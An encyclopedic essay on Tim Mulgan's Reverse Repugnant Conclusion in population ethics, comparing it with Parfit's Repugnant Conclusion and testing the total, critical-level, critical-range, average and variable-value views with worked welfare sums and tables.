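# Tim Mulgan's Reverse Repugnant Conclusion

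## What the conclusion says and where it comes from

The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any world of ten billion people in agony, there is a worse world in which a vast number of people have lives that fall just short of being worth living. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Tim Mulgan gave the claim this form in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* (2002). He argued that total utilitarianism implies it, and that it is at least as hard to accept as the better-known Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit had drawn from the same theory in 1984. Philosophers use both conclusions to test theories, because anyone who holds a theory that implies one of them must either believe the conclusion or give up the theory.

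### Welfare levels and the total view

A population axiology is a theory of which populations are better than others when they differ in size and in how well people's lives go. It compares populations using each person's welfare level, a number for how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) formalizes this by assuming an ordered set of lifetime welfare levels and defining a population as a function that assigns to each level the number of people who live at it. This definition leaves out who these people are and when and where they live.

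One level in the set is the zero level. Lives above it are worth living, and lives below it are not. A life at −1 may contain plenty of good things, but on balance it is slightly bad for the person who lives it. Which lives fall on which side depends on one's theory of welfare. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) gives the example of a life of a few happy days. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, would call it worth living. An objective list theorist, who thinks some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, might place it below zero.

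Total utilitarianism, or the total view, holds that one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. The theory need not be hedonistic. In Parfit's formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes, the best outcome, other things being equal, is the one with "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living".

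Adding lives together in this way presupposes that one life can be half as much worth living as another. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit admitted that such claims may seem implausibly precise, but he offered a way to make sense of them. Suppose that people's quality of life falls. If it would take much more than a second fall of the same size before their lives ceased to be worth living, then their lives are still more than half as much worth living as before. Two lives at the lower level therefore add up to more than one at the original level, "just as two bottles more than half-full hold more than a bottleful". The comparison works only because quality of life is measured from a zero level, below which lives are not worth living.

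### Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit came to his conclusion through a puzzle about identity. A pregnant woman has an illness that will leave her child with a permanent disability unless she takes a simple treatment. She ought to take it, apparently because her child will then have a better life. A second woman is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disability, but if she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child. It seems that she ought to wait. But a child conceived later would come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different child, which means that waiting is not better for the child she would have had now. Parfit thought that this difference should not change the verdict. One direct way to get that result is to judge outcomes impersonally, by how much welfare they contain, regardless of who benefits. The total view does this, but it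 runs into problems when the number of people differs too.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that for any population of ten billion or more people, all with "a very high quality of life", one can imagine a far larger population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living". The first population is usually called A and the second Z. Holding other things equal sets aside promises, rights and anything else that might affect a real choice. Everyone within each population has the same level of welfare, so inequality plays no part either.

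A life in Z is barely good, and Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, describe two ways a life could be like that. It might contain great ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies, or its good things might all be poor, as in a life of assembly-line work, potatoes and piped music. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, suggests even lower lives, those of simple creatures such as oysters, which are short and contain only mild pleasures.

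Earlier writers had come close to the same result. William Whewell objected in 1852 that if quantity of pleasure is the test of conduct, humans would have a duty to sacrifice their own happiness whenever this produced a surplus of pleasure for cats, dogs and hogs. Henry Sidgwick, whom Arrhenius and Bykvist quote at length, wrote that on utilitarian principles population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which may be well past the point at which the average is highest. J. M. E. McTaggart applied the same reasoning to a single life in 1927. He compared a million years of knowledge, love and intense consciousness with an oyster-like life that has very slightly more pleasure than pain, and held that the oyster-like life would be better if it went on long enough. McTaggart expected readers to find this repugnant, and Nebel remarks that many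 of them do.

Parfit added evidence that the conclusion is hard to escape even for people who have never accepted the total view. His Mere Addition Paradox begins with A and forms A+ by adding an equally large group of people whose lives are somewhat less good than those in A but well worth living. The addition harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. B is a population of the same size as A+ in which everyone has the same welfare, slightly above the average in A+ and below the level in A. B has a higher average than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better than A+, and therefore better than A. Repeating the two steps eventually implies that Z is better than A. To avoid this conclusion, one must reject one of the steps, deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, or deny that all these populations are comparable.

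Some philosophers reply that no outcome can be better or worse than another in an impersonal sense, and that the question about A and Z therefore has no answer. Parfit (2016) rejected this view because it implies that a world in which everyone's life was full of suffering would be no worse than a world in which everyone had a very good life. He called this "another Repugnant Conclusion".

### Mulgan's four worlds

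Mulgan keeps Parfit's A and Z and adds a negative counterpart to each. In A-minus, "ten billion people live long lives of unalloyed excruciating agony" (Mulgan, quoted by Mogensen). Z-minus contains a vast number of people whose lives are "almost but not quite worth living". The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any world like A-minus, some world like Z-minus is worse.

The conclusion is that, given a world of ten billion lives of agony, some number of slightly bad lives would make a worse world. This is weaker than the claim that every large population of slightly bad lives would be worse than the world of agony. The comparison is between complete populations, so nobody moves from A-minus to Z-minus, and nobody in either world gains relief at another's expense. The only question is which world would be worse if it existed.

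Mulgan's word "unalloyed" rules out any consolation in A-minus. The lives in Z-minus are more open to interpretation, and Arrhenius and Bykvist's two pictures of a barely good life have obvious negative versions. A life may fall just below zero because its agonies slightly outweigh its ecstasies, or because it is drab throughout and slightly more unpleasant than pleasant. The contrast with A-minus is starkest in the drab version, in which nobody in Z-minus ever suffers greatly. If every life in Z-minus contained long stretches of agony, a vast Z-minus would contain far more agony than A-minus, and it would be much less surprising that Z-minus was worse. The total view treats the two versions alike because the lives have the same welfare level, so it implies the conclusion even in the drab version.

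### Both conclusions from one set of numbers

Nebel illustrates the standard picture with a scale on which an excellent life has a welfare level of +100 and a life barely worth living has a level of +1. Suppose also that a life of agony has a level of −100 and a life almost worth living has a level of −1. Ten billion lives at +100 add up to one trillion, so on the total view any population of more than one trillion people at +1 is better, because its sum is greater. Ten billion lives at −100 add up to minus one trillion, so any population of more than one trillion people at −1 is worse, because its sum is lower. With 1.1 trillion people in each of the larger worlds, the four worlds rank as follows, from best to worst.

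| World | Lives | People | Welfare level | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | barely worth living | 1.1 trillion | +1 | +1.1 trillion |
| A | excellent | 10 billion | +100 | +1 trillion |
| A-minus | in agony | 10 billion | −100 | −1 trillion |
| Z-minus | almost worth living | 1.1 trillion | −1 | −1.1 trillion |

The conclusion does not depend on the particular figures. If *n* people live at level −*a*, and the people in the larger world live at −*e*, where *e* is smaller than *a* but above zero, the larger world is worse as soon as it has more than *n* × *a*/*e* inhabitants. If the lives in Z-minus are raised to −0.01, a level few people could distinguish from zero, the threshold rises from one trillion to 100 trillion, but it remains finite however close to zero the negative level is. This follows from the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that any positive number,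 however small, exceeds any other if added to itself enough times. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Parfit compares this to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which together may hold more milk than a few full bottles. Whether welfare adds up in this way is a substantive question, and Nebel's own version of the total view depends on denying that it does.

The two derivations are the same. Let W(X) be the sum of welfare in population X, and let −X be the population with the same number of people in which every life has the opposite sign, so a life at +40 becomes one at −40. Then W(−X) = −W(X). On the total view, X is better than Y exactly when W(X) is greater than W(Y). This holds exactly when W(−X) is less than W(−Y), which means −X is worse than −Y. Changing the sign of every life therefore reverses the ranking of any two populations. Since Z is better than A, Z-minus must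 be worse than A-minus. A defender of the total view cannot accept the reasoning in Parfit's case and find a mistake in Mulgan's.

Oddly, the best and worst of the four worlds in the table are Z and Z-minus, even though a life in one differs from a life in the other by only two points on a scale where 200 points separate an excellent life from one of agony.

Mulgan's claim that the reverse conclusion is at least as repugnant as Parfit's rests on intuition, since symmetry in the theory does not guarantee that people will react to both conclusions in the same way. Nebel likewise writes that the reverse conclusion seems no less repugnant to many people, and Mogensen writes that many find it very hard to believe.

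One might distrust these reactions because nobody can picture a trillion lives. Parfit considered the same suspicion about reactions to his own conclusion. He granted that people misjudge very large numbers, which is why many underestimate what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But those who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe that *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good lives, and a person can understand "no number" without picturing a trillion of anything. Someone who thinks that no number of nearly worthwhile lives could be worse than ten billion lives of torture can give the same answer, though it shows only that the belief is intelligible, not that it is true.

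### Rival uses of the name

Arrhenius and Bykvist had already used the label "Reversed Repugnant Conclusion" in 1995 for a different claim. According to that claim, for any population of at least five billion people with a good quality of life, there is a much smaller population with a slightly better quality of life that would be better, even though its total welfare is much lower. The average view, on which one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher, implies this claim. For example, it ranks one person at +51 above ten billion people at +50. The total view ranks the ten billion higher, because their welfare adds up to 500 billion rather than 51.

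All the lives in that comparison are good ones. Parfit's conclusion lets quantity make up for any loss of quality. Arrhenius and Bykvist reverse the direction of that trade, letting quality make up for any loss of quantity. Mulgan keeps Parfit's direction but applies it to lives with negative rather than positive welfare.

Arrhenius and Bykvist also use the name for a variant in which the small population has a much higher quality of life but the same or lower total welfare. A single theory can imply both this variant and Parfit's conclusion. Suppose a population's value is its total welfare plus twice its average welfare. Two people at level 3 then score 12, as do six people at level 1.5 and one person at level 4. Adding a few people at level 1.5 to the six, or slightly improving the one person's life, gives a population that scores higher than the original pair.

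Mulgan was not the first to state the negative conclusion either. Nebel, who calls it the "negative repugnant conclusion", credits it to two 1998 papers, one by Charles Blackorby and colleagues and one by Erik Carlson. According to Mogensen, Carlson already used the name "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion". Carlson's discussion is in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics* (1998), which pairs a trilemma that grew out of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox with "a kind of mirror image" of it. Mulgan cites neither 1998 paper in his notes, though he does cite earlier work by Blackorby and two co-authors. Nebel's wording is a little more general than Mulgan's, covering any number of horrible lives rather than ten billion, but the total view implies both because the calculation above works for any starting number.

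Nebel instead credits Mulgan with observing that the negative conclusion becomes more repugnant as one's standard for a life worth living rises.

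## Why moving the zero level does not rescue the total view

Many defenders of the total view reply to Parfit that life in Z is better than he makes it sound. If lives barely worth living are fairly pleasant, there may be nothing repugnant in preferring a vast number of them to ten billion excellent lives. Mulgan wrote his paper to rebut this reply, arguing that making Z more attractive in this way makes the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

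### The case for a better Z

Tännsjö (2002) gives the fullest version of the defence in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, published in the same issue of *Utilitas* as Mulgan's paper. Tännsjö thinks people recoil from Z because they imagine lives far worse than their own. According to Petersen's reconstruction in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö answers that affluent people in developed countries, including most readers of philosophy articles, themselves have lives barely worth living. If so, Z is a very large number of people living much as they do.

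In a later paper, *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) describes how such a life might add up. People sleep for a third of it, feel low for another third because of anxiety, bereavement or unrequited love, and are quite happy only in the remaining third. The total might come to +1. Tännsjö suggests that many ordinary lives may even fall below zero, and he credits John Mackie with being the first to take this view.

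In *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996), the article of his that Mulgan cites, Ryberg also concluded that Parfit's conclusion is acceptable. He set out the psychology in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* (2004). He argued that a privileged person's day is mostly neutral, that its good experiences do not greatly outweigh the bad, and that selective memory is one of the things that hide this.

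Wolf (2004), in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, reaches a similar view of Z by asking where the zero level lies. He infers that it is above the point where a person is indifferent between living on and suicide. People at that point are usually miserable, and fear of death may be all that keeps them alive. If a child would always be just well enough off to refrain from suicide, most prospective parents would think that a strong reason not to conceive the child. Wolf prefers to call the lives in Z "barely good".

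Mulgan also cites Christoph Fehige, Partha Dasgupta and Yew-Kwang Ng, and he groups all three with Ryberg as total utilitarians who do not set the zero level especially low, though their views differ. Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having had the preference. If so, satisfied preferences never raise a life above zero and frustrated ones lower it below zero, so the best possible life is at zero and there are no lives at +1 to fill Z. Mulgan cites a page of Dasgupta's 1994 article on savings and fertility. But Dasgupta was not a straightforward total utilitarian, since Wolf reports that in 1989 he recommended giving less weight to the well-being of possible people. Mulgan finds a view similar to Dasgupta's in Ng's 1989 article, which describes a theory on which extra lives add less value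 as the population grows. But Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) points out that Ng did not endorse that theory and prefers the total view.

### Doubts about the defence on its own ground

Petersen doubts that privileged lives are so close to zero. He imagines a comfortable man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis. The man takes up chess and darts, but they don't come close to making up for the loss. His life is significantly worse but surely still worth living, which would be impossible if it had been barely worth living before. Tännsjö replies that disabled people have told him that, once they had adapted, their lives were different but no worse. Petersen accepts that this is often true, but doubts that it always is. He taught philosophy to mentally ill people at a day centre, and all those he talked to said that their lives were much worse than before the illness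 but still worth living. A handful of conversations on each side is thin evidence, but Petersen needs only some exceptions to Tännsjö's general claim about privileged lives.

Arrhenius and Bykvist had raised a different objection in 1995. They held that Parfit's conclusion is repugnant because it implies that, however good the lives in a population are, some population of much worse lives would be better, not because the quality of life in Z is low. Petersen reports a later version from Arrhenius. Suppose everyone alive today really is just above zero, and humanity can either grow enormously at that level or stay the same size and make everyone's life excellent. Arrhenius finds it obvious that the second future is better. Petersen does not, and compares the decision to choosing between giving one's elderly father fifty more years of drug-induced bliss and having a child with an ordinary life.

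Tännsjö replies to Arrhenius that if ordinary lives are like those in Z, nobody can imagine a life in A, so nobody can trust an intuition that A is better. This reply does not help with Mulgan's case, because people can imagine agony well enough to fear it, and if ordinary lives are close to zero, they can also easily imagine a life just below zero.

### Moving the zero level

Mulgan's reply does not require Petersen or Arrhenius to be right. He grants that lives barely worth living are pleasant. Lives in Z are just above the zero level and lives in Z-minus are just below it, so if the first are pleasant, the second must be nearly as pleasant. The lives of agony in A-minus are as bad as before. The total view still implies that Z-minus is worse than A-minus if it contains enough people, because totals are calculated the same way wherever zero lies. A defender of the total view must therefore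 say that a world of nearly pleasant lives is worse than a world of torture.

In the earlier example, the zero level can be raised from 0 to 40 while each number still describes the same life. Lives in Z are then at 41 and lives in Z-minus at 39. A life of agony at −100 is now 140 points below zero, so ten billion of them total −1.4 trillion. Each life in Z-minus is one point below zero, so on the total view, more than 1.4 trillion people at 39 would make a worse world than ten billion people in agony.

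| Zero level | Lives in Z | Lives in Z-minus | Z is better than A with more than | Z-minus is worse than A-minus with more than | Points from A down to Z | Points from Z-minus down to A-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −39 | −41 | 1.4 trillion people | 600 billion people | 139 | 59 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 trillion people | 1 trillion people | 99 | 99 |
| 40 | 41 | 39 | 600 billion people | 1.4 trillion people | 59 | 139 |

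Raising the zero level narrows the gap between an excellent life and a life in Z, which makes Parfit's conclusion easier to accept. But it widens the gap between a life in Z-minus and a life of agony by the same amount. The two gaps always add up to 198 points, so no choice of zero level can narrow both. Lowering the level to −40 has the opposite effect. The lives in Z-minus are then grim, so it is less shocking that enough of them could be worse than A-minus. But the lives in Z are almost as grim, and the total view ranks 1.5 trillion of them above ten billion excellent lives.

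Repugnance need not grow in step with these gaps, so one could look for a zero level at which both conclusions are tolerable. Lives near that level would have to be good enough that a vast number of them could plausibly be better than A, and bad enough that a vast number could plausibly be worse than A-minus. Someone who thinks a certain drab life meets both conditions has already accepted both conclusions on their merits, and moving the zero level has done little to make them acceptable.

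Nebel restates Mulgan's point without numbers. Suppose most affluent Westerners have lives barely worth living. A life very nearly worth living may then be only slightly worse than theirs. On the total view, some population of people only slightly worse off than affluent Westerners would be worse than a population of billions tortured for their entire lives. Tännsjö's suggestion that many ordinary lives are below zero makes the problem worse for him, because Z-minus could then consist of people with lives like those of many people today.

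Fehige's view raises the zero level to the very top of the scale. On his account, a life in which every wish comes true except one trivial one is slightly bad. If frustrations add up, enough of these almost perfect lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

### Accepting both conclusions

A total utilitarian can give up the claim that Z is pleasant and accept both conclusions. In a 2004 chapter, Ryberg denies that an adequate theory must block Parfit's conclusion, and someone could extend this denial to Mulgan's. This response depends on whether there are good reasons to believe the conclusions and to distrust the intuitions against them.

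Huemer offers both for Parfit's conclusion. He endorses the total view, which commits him to the negative case, but he does not discuss that case, though he lists Mulgan's paper among his references. His main argument adapts Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox so that the first step benefits the original people too. One million people at level 100 rise to 101, and 99 million more join them at level 1. Then all 100 million move to level 3, which raises total and average welfare and removes inequality. Both steps seem to be improvements, so Huemer concludes that the larger population is better than the original million.

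Huemer's proof does not work when the welfare levels are negative. If one million people at −100 are lowered to −101 and 99 million people are added at −1, the result is clearly worse. Moving everyone to −3 then lowers the total from −200 million to −300 million, but it also removes the inequality and raises the million worst-off people from −101 to −3. Anyone who gives weight to equality, or special weight to the worst off, can call this an improvement. In the positive version equality and total welfare both favour the final step, but here they conflict, so a person could accept Huemer's proof and still reject Mulgan's conclusion.

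A simpler argument of Huemer's applies better to the negative case. He reasons that worthwhile lives are good, that more of them are better, and that each additional life does not count for less as their number grows, so enough of them can exceed any amount of value. The negative version holds that lives below zero are bad, that more of them are worse, and that each additional one is as bad as the last, so enough of them can exceed any amount of badness. Huemer expects most people to accept that the badness of additional unhappy lives does not diminish, since creating a miserable person seems just as bad however many there already are. The negative premises are arguably easier to accept than the positive ones. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny that slight badness and agony add up on a single scale, as lexical views do.

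Huemer also argues that people may underrate Z because they find large numbers hard to imagine and underestimate how small quantities add up. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick could be folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Huemer applies this point to the belief that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. Drawing on Alastair Norcross, he argues that anyone who believes this should want a drastically lower speed limit, which would save lives and only inconvenience people.

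This is the most relevant of Huemer's examples because it is a negative comparison, as Mulgan's conclusion requires. But it is not decisive. Each driver gains the convenience in return for bearing a small share of the risk, and may reasonably think the bargain worthwhile, whereas nobody in A-minus gets anything in return. Parfit's answer about large numbers, that a person can understand "no number" without picturing a trillion, also applies here.

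Another possible bias is that people ask themselves which world they would rather live in. Huemer reports a correction that Tännsjö proposed in 2002, which is to compare the certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of not existing. Some of Tännsjö's critics thought these odds arbitrary, but the test is easy to apply to Mulgan's worlds. With 1.1 trillion people in Z-minus, the choice is between a certain life at −1 and a 1-in-110 chance of a lifetime of agony, with no life otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, at about −0.91, yet many people would surely choose the life at −1. With the zero level at 40 and 1.5 trillion people in Z-minus, the certain option is a nearly pleasant life at 39, and the chance of agony is 1 in 150. A dislike of risk may explain part of the preference for the safe life, but the intuition remains after Tännsjö's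 correction.

The last bias Huemer describes is the closest to the defence that Mulgan attacked. Huemer argues that people are bad at judging lives near zero and may mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Correcting for this does not help the total view in the negative case, because if people cannot tell such lives apart, a person who comes to see Z as pleasant should see Z-minus as pleasant too. The bias also weakens an argument Huemer uses against critical-level theories. Some of these theories imply that enough slightly *good* lives would be worse than a million horrible ones, which he calls much less plausible than Parfit's conclusion. His own theory implies the same about enough slightly *bad* lives. The two cases differ in principle, because only the slightly good lives are good for the people who live them, but on his own account intuition is poor at detecting that difference.

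Tännsjö briefly addresses the negative case in his 2020 paper. He considers prioritarianism, on which a change in welfare matters more the worse off the person is. He says that a prioritarian who adds up weighted welfare must accept the reverse conclusion, but can take comfort from Nils Holtug's remark that it will take more people to make the larger world worse. If agony counted three times as much, for example, the threshold in the original example would rise from one trillion people at −1 to three trillion, which would do little to reassure someone who thinks no number would be enough.

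In a more ambitious reply in the same paper, Tännsjö argues that the intuition against Parfit's conclusion counts as evidence only if it holds however one fills in the details. He imagines an A of ten billion contented blue whales, each with a total of +1,000, and a Z of ordinary people at +1, and he doubts that A still seems better. One could try the same argument on the negative conclusion. A life might be very bad overall only because it is slightly bad and extremely long. At a loss of one point every 80 years, it would take 8,000 years to reach −100, and it is not repugnant to think that enough shorter lives of the same kind would be worse. But Mulgan rules this out by stipulating that everyone in A-minus is in unalloyed agony. Tännsjö concedes that a single case in which no Z is better than A would make Parfit's conclusion false. By the same logic, if there is even one world of agony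 that no Z-minus could be worse than, the negative conclusion is false, and so is the total view.

### Are lives on either side of zero nearly alike?

Mulgan's reply assumes that a life just above zero closely resembles a life just below it. The two are not always alike, since a life at +1 may be full of music and friendship but also of pain, while a life at −1 is merely dull. But the total view has the same implication whatever the lives contain, so a critic can choose a pair that does match, such as any life at +1 and the same life with enough toothache added to lower it to −1.

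Petersen's distinction between two senses of "barely worth living" suggests another way to separate the lives. The phrase may describe a whole life whose total is just above zero, or a life in which each day is just above zero. At 0.001 points a day, 80 years total about +29, and at −0.001 points a day they total about −29, so lives that feel almost the same from day to day can differ greatly as wholes. This does not help the total view, which also implies the conclusion for lives whose totals are only just below zero. Petersen describes a life that is neutral throughout except for a single good moment. Its negative counterpart is neutral except for one moment of mild pain, and enough of these lives would still make a world worse than A-minus.

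A better way to separate the lives is to replace the zero level with a band. Wolf, following John Broome, thinks the boundary between good and bad lives is vague. If the band of lives that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad is wide, the lives just above it could be pleasant and the lives just below it grim, and both conclusions would be easier to accept. But a narrow band would hardly weaken Mulgan's argument, and he thinks a very broad "zone of indifference" is implausible. The band would also have to affect how populations compare, which means giving up the total view as it stands.

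## How rival theories fare on the same test

On the total view, adding a life always makes the world better if the life is good for the person who lives it, and worse if it is bad for them. This is not always true on rival theories. Some change the level at which an added life begins to improve the world, and others make the value of an added life depend on how many people there already are or how well off they are.

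### Critical levels

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed number *c*, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. The total view is the special case in which *c* is zero. The three economists set *c* above zero to block Parfit's conclusion. If *c* is 5, a life at +1 contributes −4, so Z has negative value however many people it contains, and A is better.

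This makes the negative case worse. Ten billion lives at −100 contribute −105 each, or −1.05 trillion in total, while a life at −1 contributes −6. Z-minus is therefore worse than A-minus if it contains more than 175 billion people, whereas on the total view it would take more than a trillion. Lives at +4 are worth living but contribute −1 each, so more than 1.05 trillion of them are also worse than ten billion lives of agony.

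*An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* introduced names for results of this kind. The Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. When *c* is 5, for example, adding one person at −1 is better than adding seven people at +4. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion is that for any population in which everyone has negative welfare, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive welfare.

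A critical level below zero has the opposite effect. If *c* is −5, a life at −1 contributes +4, so no number of them is worse than A-minus. The lives that can outweigh agony are now at −6 and below, which makes the negative conclusion somewhat easier to accept. But a life at −4 contributes +1, so a world of more than 1.05 trillion such people, whose lives are not worth living, is better than a world of ten billion people with excellent lives. Thornley discusses this result as the "Mirrored Sadistic Conclusion" in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*.

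| Critical level | Lives that can be better than A | More than | Lives that can be worse than A-minus | More than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 1.05 trillion people | −6 | 950 billion people |
| 0 | +1 | 1 trillion people | −1 | 1 trillion people |
| 5 | +6 | 950 billion people | +4 | 1.05 trillion people |

Critical-level theory gives the same sums as raising the zero level within the total view, but it leaves the zero level where it is. A total utilitarian who raises the zero level can at least say that the lives in Z-minus are bad for the people who live them, while a critical-level theorist has to accept that lives at +4 are good for the people who live them and yet make the world worse.

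Thornley generalizes Mulgan's argument so that it no longer depends on where zero lies. The argument uses pairs of lives that are identical except that one has a gumdrop's worth less pleasure and a hangnail's worth more pain. On any critical-level view, the critical level falls between the two lives in some such pair. Enough of the slightly better lives are then better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse lives are worse than any population of awful lives. The first result is hard to believe if the two lives are poor, and the second is hard to believe if they are quite good.

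### A range of critical levels

A critical-level theorist might answer Mulgan by keeping the positive critical level and placing the zero level very low. Lives just short of being worth living would then be dreadful, so it would be less shocking that enough of them could be worse than A-minus. Mulgan replies in a note that a very low zero level is in practice largely indistinguishable from a negative critical level, and that both lead to an "implausibly broad zone of indifference". The zone would have to run from dreadful lives to rather good ones, and adding a life anywhere in it would make the world neither better nor worse.

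John Broome takes the idea of such a zone more seriously. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) starts from the intuition that creating people is morally neutral if it brings no benefit to those already living, and examines whether three existing theories can accommodate it. *Weighing Lives* (Broome 2004) defends adding up welfare above a "neutral level for adding a life", which works as a critical level. According to Cullity's (2005) review of the book, also titled *Weighing Lives*, Broome acknowledges that a high neutral level makes the negative conclusion less plausible. He therefore considers replacing the single level with a range.

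The simplest version holds that adding anyone within the range leaves the world exactly as good as before. Cullity reports Broome's argument against it, which uses a range from 0 to 10. Suppose three people live at 10. Adding a fourth at 10 would produce an equally good world, and so would adding a fourth at 1. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, although they contain the same number of people and the fourth person is much better off in one.

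A critical-range view avoids this contradiction by evaluating populations at every critical level in the range. One population is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every level. If each has the greater value at some level, neither is better and they are not equally good. Thornley calls such populations incommensurable, while Broome prefers to say that it is vague which is better.

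A wide range does well on Mulgan's test. With a range from −40 to +40, lives at +1 are never better than A, because A has the greater value when *c* is 40. Lives at −1 are never worse than A-minus, because they have the greater value when *c* is −40. The lives closest to zero that can be better than A are just above +40, and the closest that can be worse than A-minus are just below −40. More than 600 billion lives at 41 are better than A, and the same number at −41 are worse than A-minus. Moving a single zero level could make either the comparison with A or the one with A-minus easier to accept, but not both.

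But most people who reject the reverse conclusion think Z-minus is *better* than A-minus, and the range does not always give that ranking. Once Z-minus has more than about 34 billion people, its value is lower than that of A-minus when *c* is 40, so the two worlds are incommensurable. The theory then no longer implies that slightly bad lives are worse than torture, but it does not imply that they are better.

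This failure to rank populations also occurs in cases that seem easy. Cullity compares four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 with three people at 10, 10 and 1, letting *c* range from 0 to 10. The first population has the higher total and average, and its worst-off members are better off. When *c* is 0, the first population scores 30 and the second 21, but when *c* is 10, they score −10 and −9, so neither counts as better. Broome calls this problem "greedy neutrality" because lives that are supposed to be neutral cancel out gains and losses.

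Thornley strengthens the objection with blank lives, which contain nothing good or bad. If the range again runs from −40 to +40, each blank life added to A contributes −40 when *c* is 40. Adding more than 50 billion of them therefore gives the enlarged population a lower value than A-minus at that level. On this view, ten billion excellent lives together with these blank lives are not better than ten billion lives of agony. Narrowing the range only increases the number of blank lives required.

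He also finds an odd jump at the edge of any range. Suppose a life whose only good or bad feature is two seconds of suffering falls just below the range, and a similar life with one second of suffering falls just inside it. No number of the one-second lives could then be worse than a single two-second life, even if together they contained centuries of suffering. Someone who denies that mild pains can outweigh agony can still accept that many seconds of suffering can outweigh two.

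Broome accepts these difficulties. According to Cullity, he looks for the least implausible compromise, a zone wide enough to soften both repugnant conclusions but not so wide that its greediness becomes intolerable. Bykvist (2007) argues that Broome's theory still seems bound to imply either Parfit's conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion. However, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that some rankings of populations avoid both while respecting anonymity, continuity, improvements in individual welfare and transfers to the worse off. It also proves that no ranking can do so if it must meet further conditions, including a weak constraint on adding lives at the zero level. Neither theorem requires a ranking to avoid the negative conclusion.

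### Averages and diminishing value

The average view avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks Z-minus above A-minus because average welfare is −1 in Z-minus, whatever its size, and −100 in A-minus. It also ranks A, with an average of 100, above Z, with an average of 1.

The average view has trouble when people are added to a bad world. Adding ten billion people at −99 to A-minus would raise the average from −100 to −99.5, which the view counts as an improvement. Parfit described a similar case, Hell Three, in which most people have lives much worse than nothing because of sadistic tyrants, who truthfully promise that any children born will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, people ought to have these children, which Parfit thought absurd. The view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with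 good ones. If 100 people live at +100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding ten people at +50 lowers it to about 95.

Variable-value views compromise between the total and average views by making each additional life matter less as the population grows. Thomas Hurka introduced the idea in 1983. A simple version multiplies average welfare by *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of people and *k* is a constant that determines how quickly the value of extra people fades. With *k* at ten billion, A has a value of 50, while a population of lives at +1 always has a value below 1, however large it is. A-minus has a value of −50, while a population of lives at −1 always has a value above −1.

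The formula avoids both conclusions by limiting how much the number of people can matter, and the limit applies to agony too. A second ten billion people at −100 would lower the value of A-minus from −50 to about −67, and a third ten billion would lower it to −75. Adding more victims could never lower it below −100, so the outcome can never be more than twice as bad as it was with the first ten billion. This conflicts with a claim Huemer thought most people would accept, that creating a miserable person is just as bad however many there already are.

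The protection also depends on the size of the first population. A world of 100 million people in agony has a value of about −0.99, and a world of more than a trillion people at −1 would be worse. The view does not imply the reverse conclusion, which concerns every large population in agony, but it implies the same kind of comparison when fewer people are in agony.

*An Impossibility Theorem* examines a similar theory that Yew-Kwang Ng described, in which the weight of each successive person shrinks by a constant fraction. If that fraction is one tenth and one person lives at 100, adding an unhappy person at −1 gives a value of about 94, while adding two people at +1 gives about 92. The theory also violates the Negative Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anyone else, always makes a population worse. The simple formula above also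 violates this principle, since adding ten billion people at −40 to A-minus raises its value from −50 to about −47.

Theodore Sider formulated, but does not endorse, a version that ranks good lives from best to worst and bad lives from worst to least bad, and gives each successive life less weight. If the world is already full of hellish lives, another one counts for almost nothing, while the first life barely worth living counts in full, so adding both is better than adding neither.

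### What happens when other people already exist

Mulgan's worlds contain only the people he describes. In reality, any new group joins others whose lives do not depend on it, including people and animals long dead. On the total view and critical-level views, these others do not affect a comparison, because they contribute the same amount to both sides. They can affect it on average and variable-value views, and Tarsney and Thomas (2024) work out the consequences in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.

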